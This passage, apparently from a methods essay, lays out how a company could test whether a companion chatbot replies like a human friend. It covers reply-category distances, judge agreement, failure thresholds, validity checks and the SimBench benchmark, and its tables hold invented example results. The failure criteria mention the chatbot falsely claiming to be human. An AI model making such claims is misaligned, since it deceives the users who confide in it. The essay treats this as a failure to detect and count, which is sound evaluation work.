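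The indicator records whether each reply mainly asks a question, sympathises, advises, jokes or briefly acknowledges the message. Friends also tell stories about their own lives, but a chatbot can't do this truthfully, so the comparison leaves those replies out. The company counts false human claims separately, because otherwise an improvement in one number could hide a problem in the other.

For the human sample, the company collects 300 messages that users have agreed to share, split equally among small complaints, good news and bad news. Twenty people answer each message as they would answer a friend, without help from a chatbot. They should resemble the chatbot's users in age and country. Half of their replies form the reference set and the other half the second human group. The chatbot writes ten replies to each message (3,000 in total).

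Here are some invented results for small complaints:

| Main thing the reply does | Reference group | Second human group | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a question | 30% | 28% | 20% |
| Sympathises | 25% | 27% | 50% |
| Advises | 15% | 14% | 25% |
| Jokes | 20% | 21% | 0% |
| Briefly acknowledges | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The distance from the reference group is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 3 percentage points for the second human group and 35 for the chatbot, which sympathises too much and never jokes. Calculating the distance separately for each kind of message would show if a chatbot jokes in reply to messages about funerals.

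Two model judges from companies unrelated to the chatbot's developer label the replies with the writers' identities hidden. Three people also label 1,000 of the replies, half written by humans and half by the chatbot. Besides the usual checks on repeated runs, the company calculates each judge's kappa with the three people's labels separately for the two halves. If a judge mislabelled friends' dry jokes as brief acknowledgements, for example, the chatbot would seem more like the friends than it was.

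The company decides in advance what would count as failure. The thresholds are judgement calls, but these would be reasonable:

- The judges fail if kappa is below 0.6 for either half, and the company then doesn't report a score.
- The chatbot fails if its distance is more than 10 points above the second human group's for any kind of message. In the example it is 32 points above, a clear failure.
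- The chatbot also fails if more than one reply in 1,000 makes a false human claim.
- The measure itself fails if a deliberately stiff, formal version of the chatbot scores as well as the normal one.

The limit on false claims to be a person is hard to check because judges miss many of them. If judges that missed nothing found no such claims in 3,000 replies, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%, since the upper 95% confidence bound is about 3/3,000. But the panel that Kim and colleagues tested found only 55% of these claims. With judges like that, the bound rises to 0.1%/0.55, or about 0.18%, so people would need to read many of the replies themselves.

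Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for validity, and the company could test its measure against each of them.

| Kind of validity | Question about the companion measure |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the five categories look reasonable to users and developers? |
| Content | Do they leave out something important that friends do, such as teasing? |
| Convergent | Do replies from higher-scoring versions also sound more like a friend's in blind human ratings? |
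| Discriminant | Is the score different from a measure of length or general ability? |
| Hypothesis | Does the formal version score worse, as everyone would expect? |
| Predictive | Does the score predict something outside the test, such as whether users find the chatbot easy to talk to? |
| Consequential | Do users of higher-scoring versions become dependent on the chatbot or see less of their friends? |

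People answering a stranger's message "as a friend" may not write as they would to a real friend, which is a weakness in the design's human sample. Real exchanges between friends would be more natural, but they usually provide only one reply to each message. A small set of them could still show whether the proportions are similar.

### One framework or several?

This design would be of little use to someone studying online deception, who needs to know whether people believe a chatbot is human, or to a shop testing its website with simulated customers. Requirements differ even within shopping. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* concludes that simulated customers may already be good enough for usability tests, where overall behaviour only has to be plausible, but are not reliable enough to compare two versions of a page, where a small error could change the winner. This supports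 having several measures, each built for one purpose.

The case for a common framework is that separate measures produce results nobody can compare. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, call existing evaluations of simulated human behaviour a "patchwork of incomparable results". They converted 20 datasets of people's choices and opinions into one multiple-choice format, and had 45 models predict how a group of people would answer. In simplified form, the score is

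S = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / distance of equal guesses from people)

If 80% of people would switch a runaway train to another track and the model predicts 68%, it is off by 12 points. Guessing 50% would be off by 30 points, so the model's error is 60% smaller and it scores 60. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models scored below 0, meaning they did worse than guessing that people split equally between the answers. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agree but worsened them where people are divided, a pattern that would be hard to find in separate studies without a common format.

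SimBench succeeds partly by being narrow. It covers multiple-choice answers from groups and leaves out conversation, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Its scores also correlate at 0.94 with those on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model may score high because it knows a lot about people, even if it doesn't behave like them.

Separate measures for each purpose therefore seem the better choice, with a shared benchmark where enough researchers need one. Researchers could still report results in a common format that gives, for each score, the definition of human-likeness used, the people who served as the standard, the date, the score of a second human group, and the judge's agreement with people, listed separately for human and model text. A common format would be far easier to agree on than a single definition of human-likeness.
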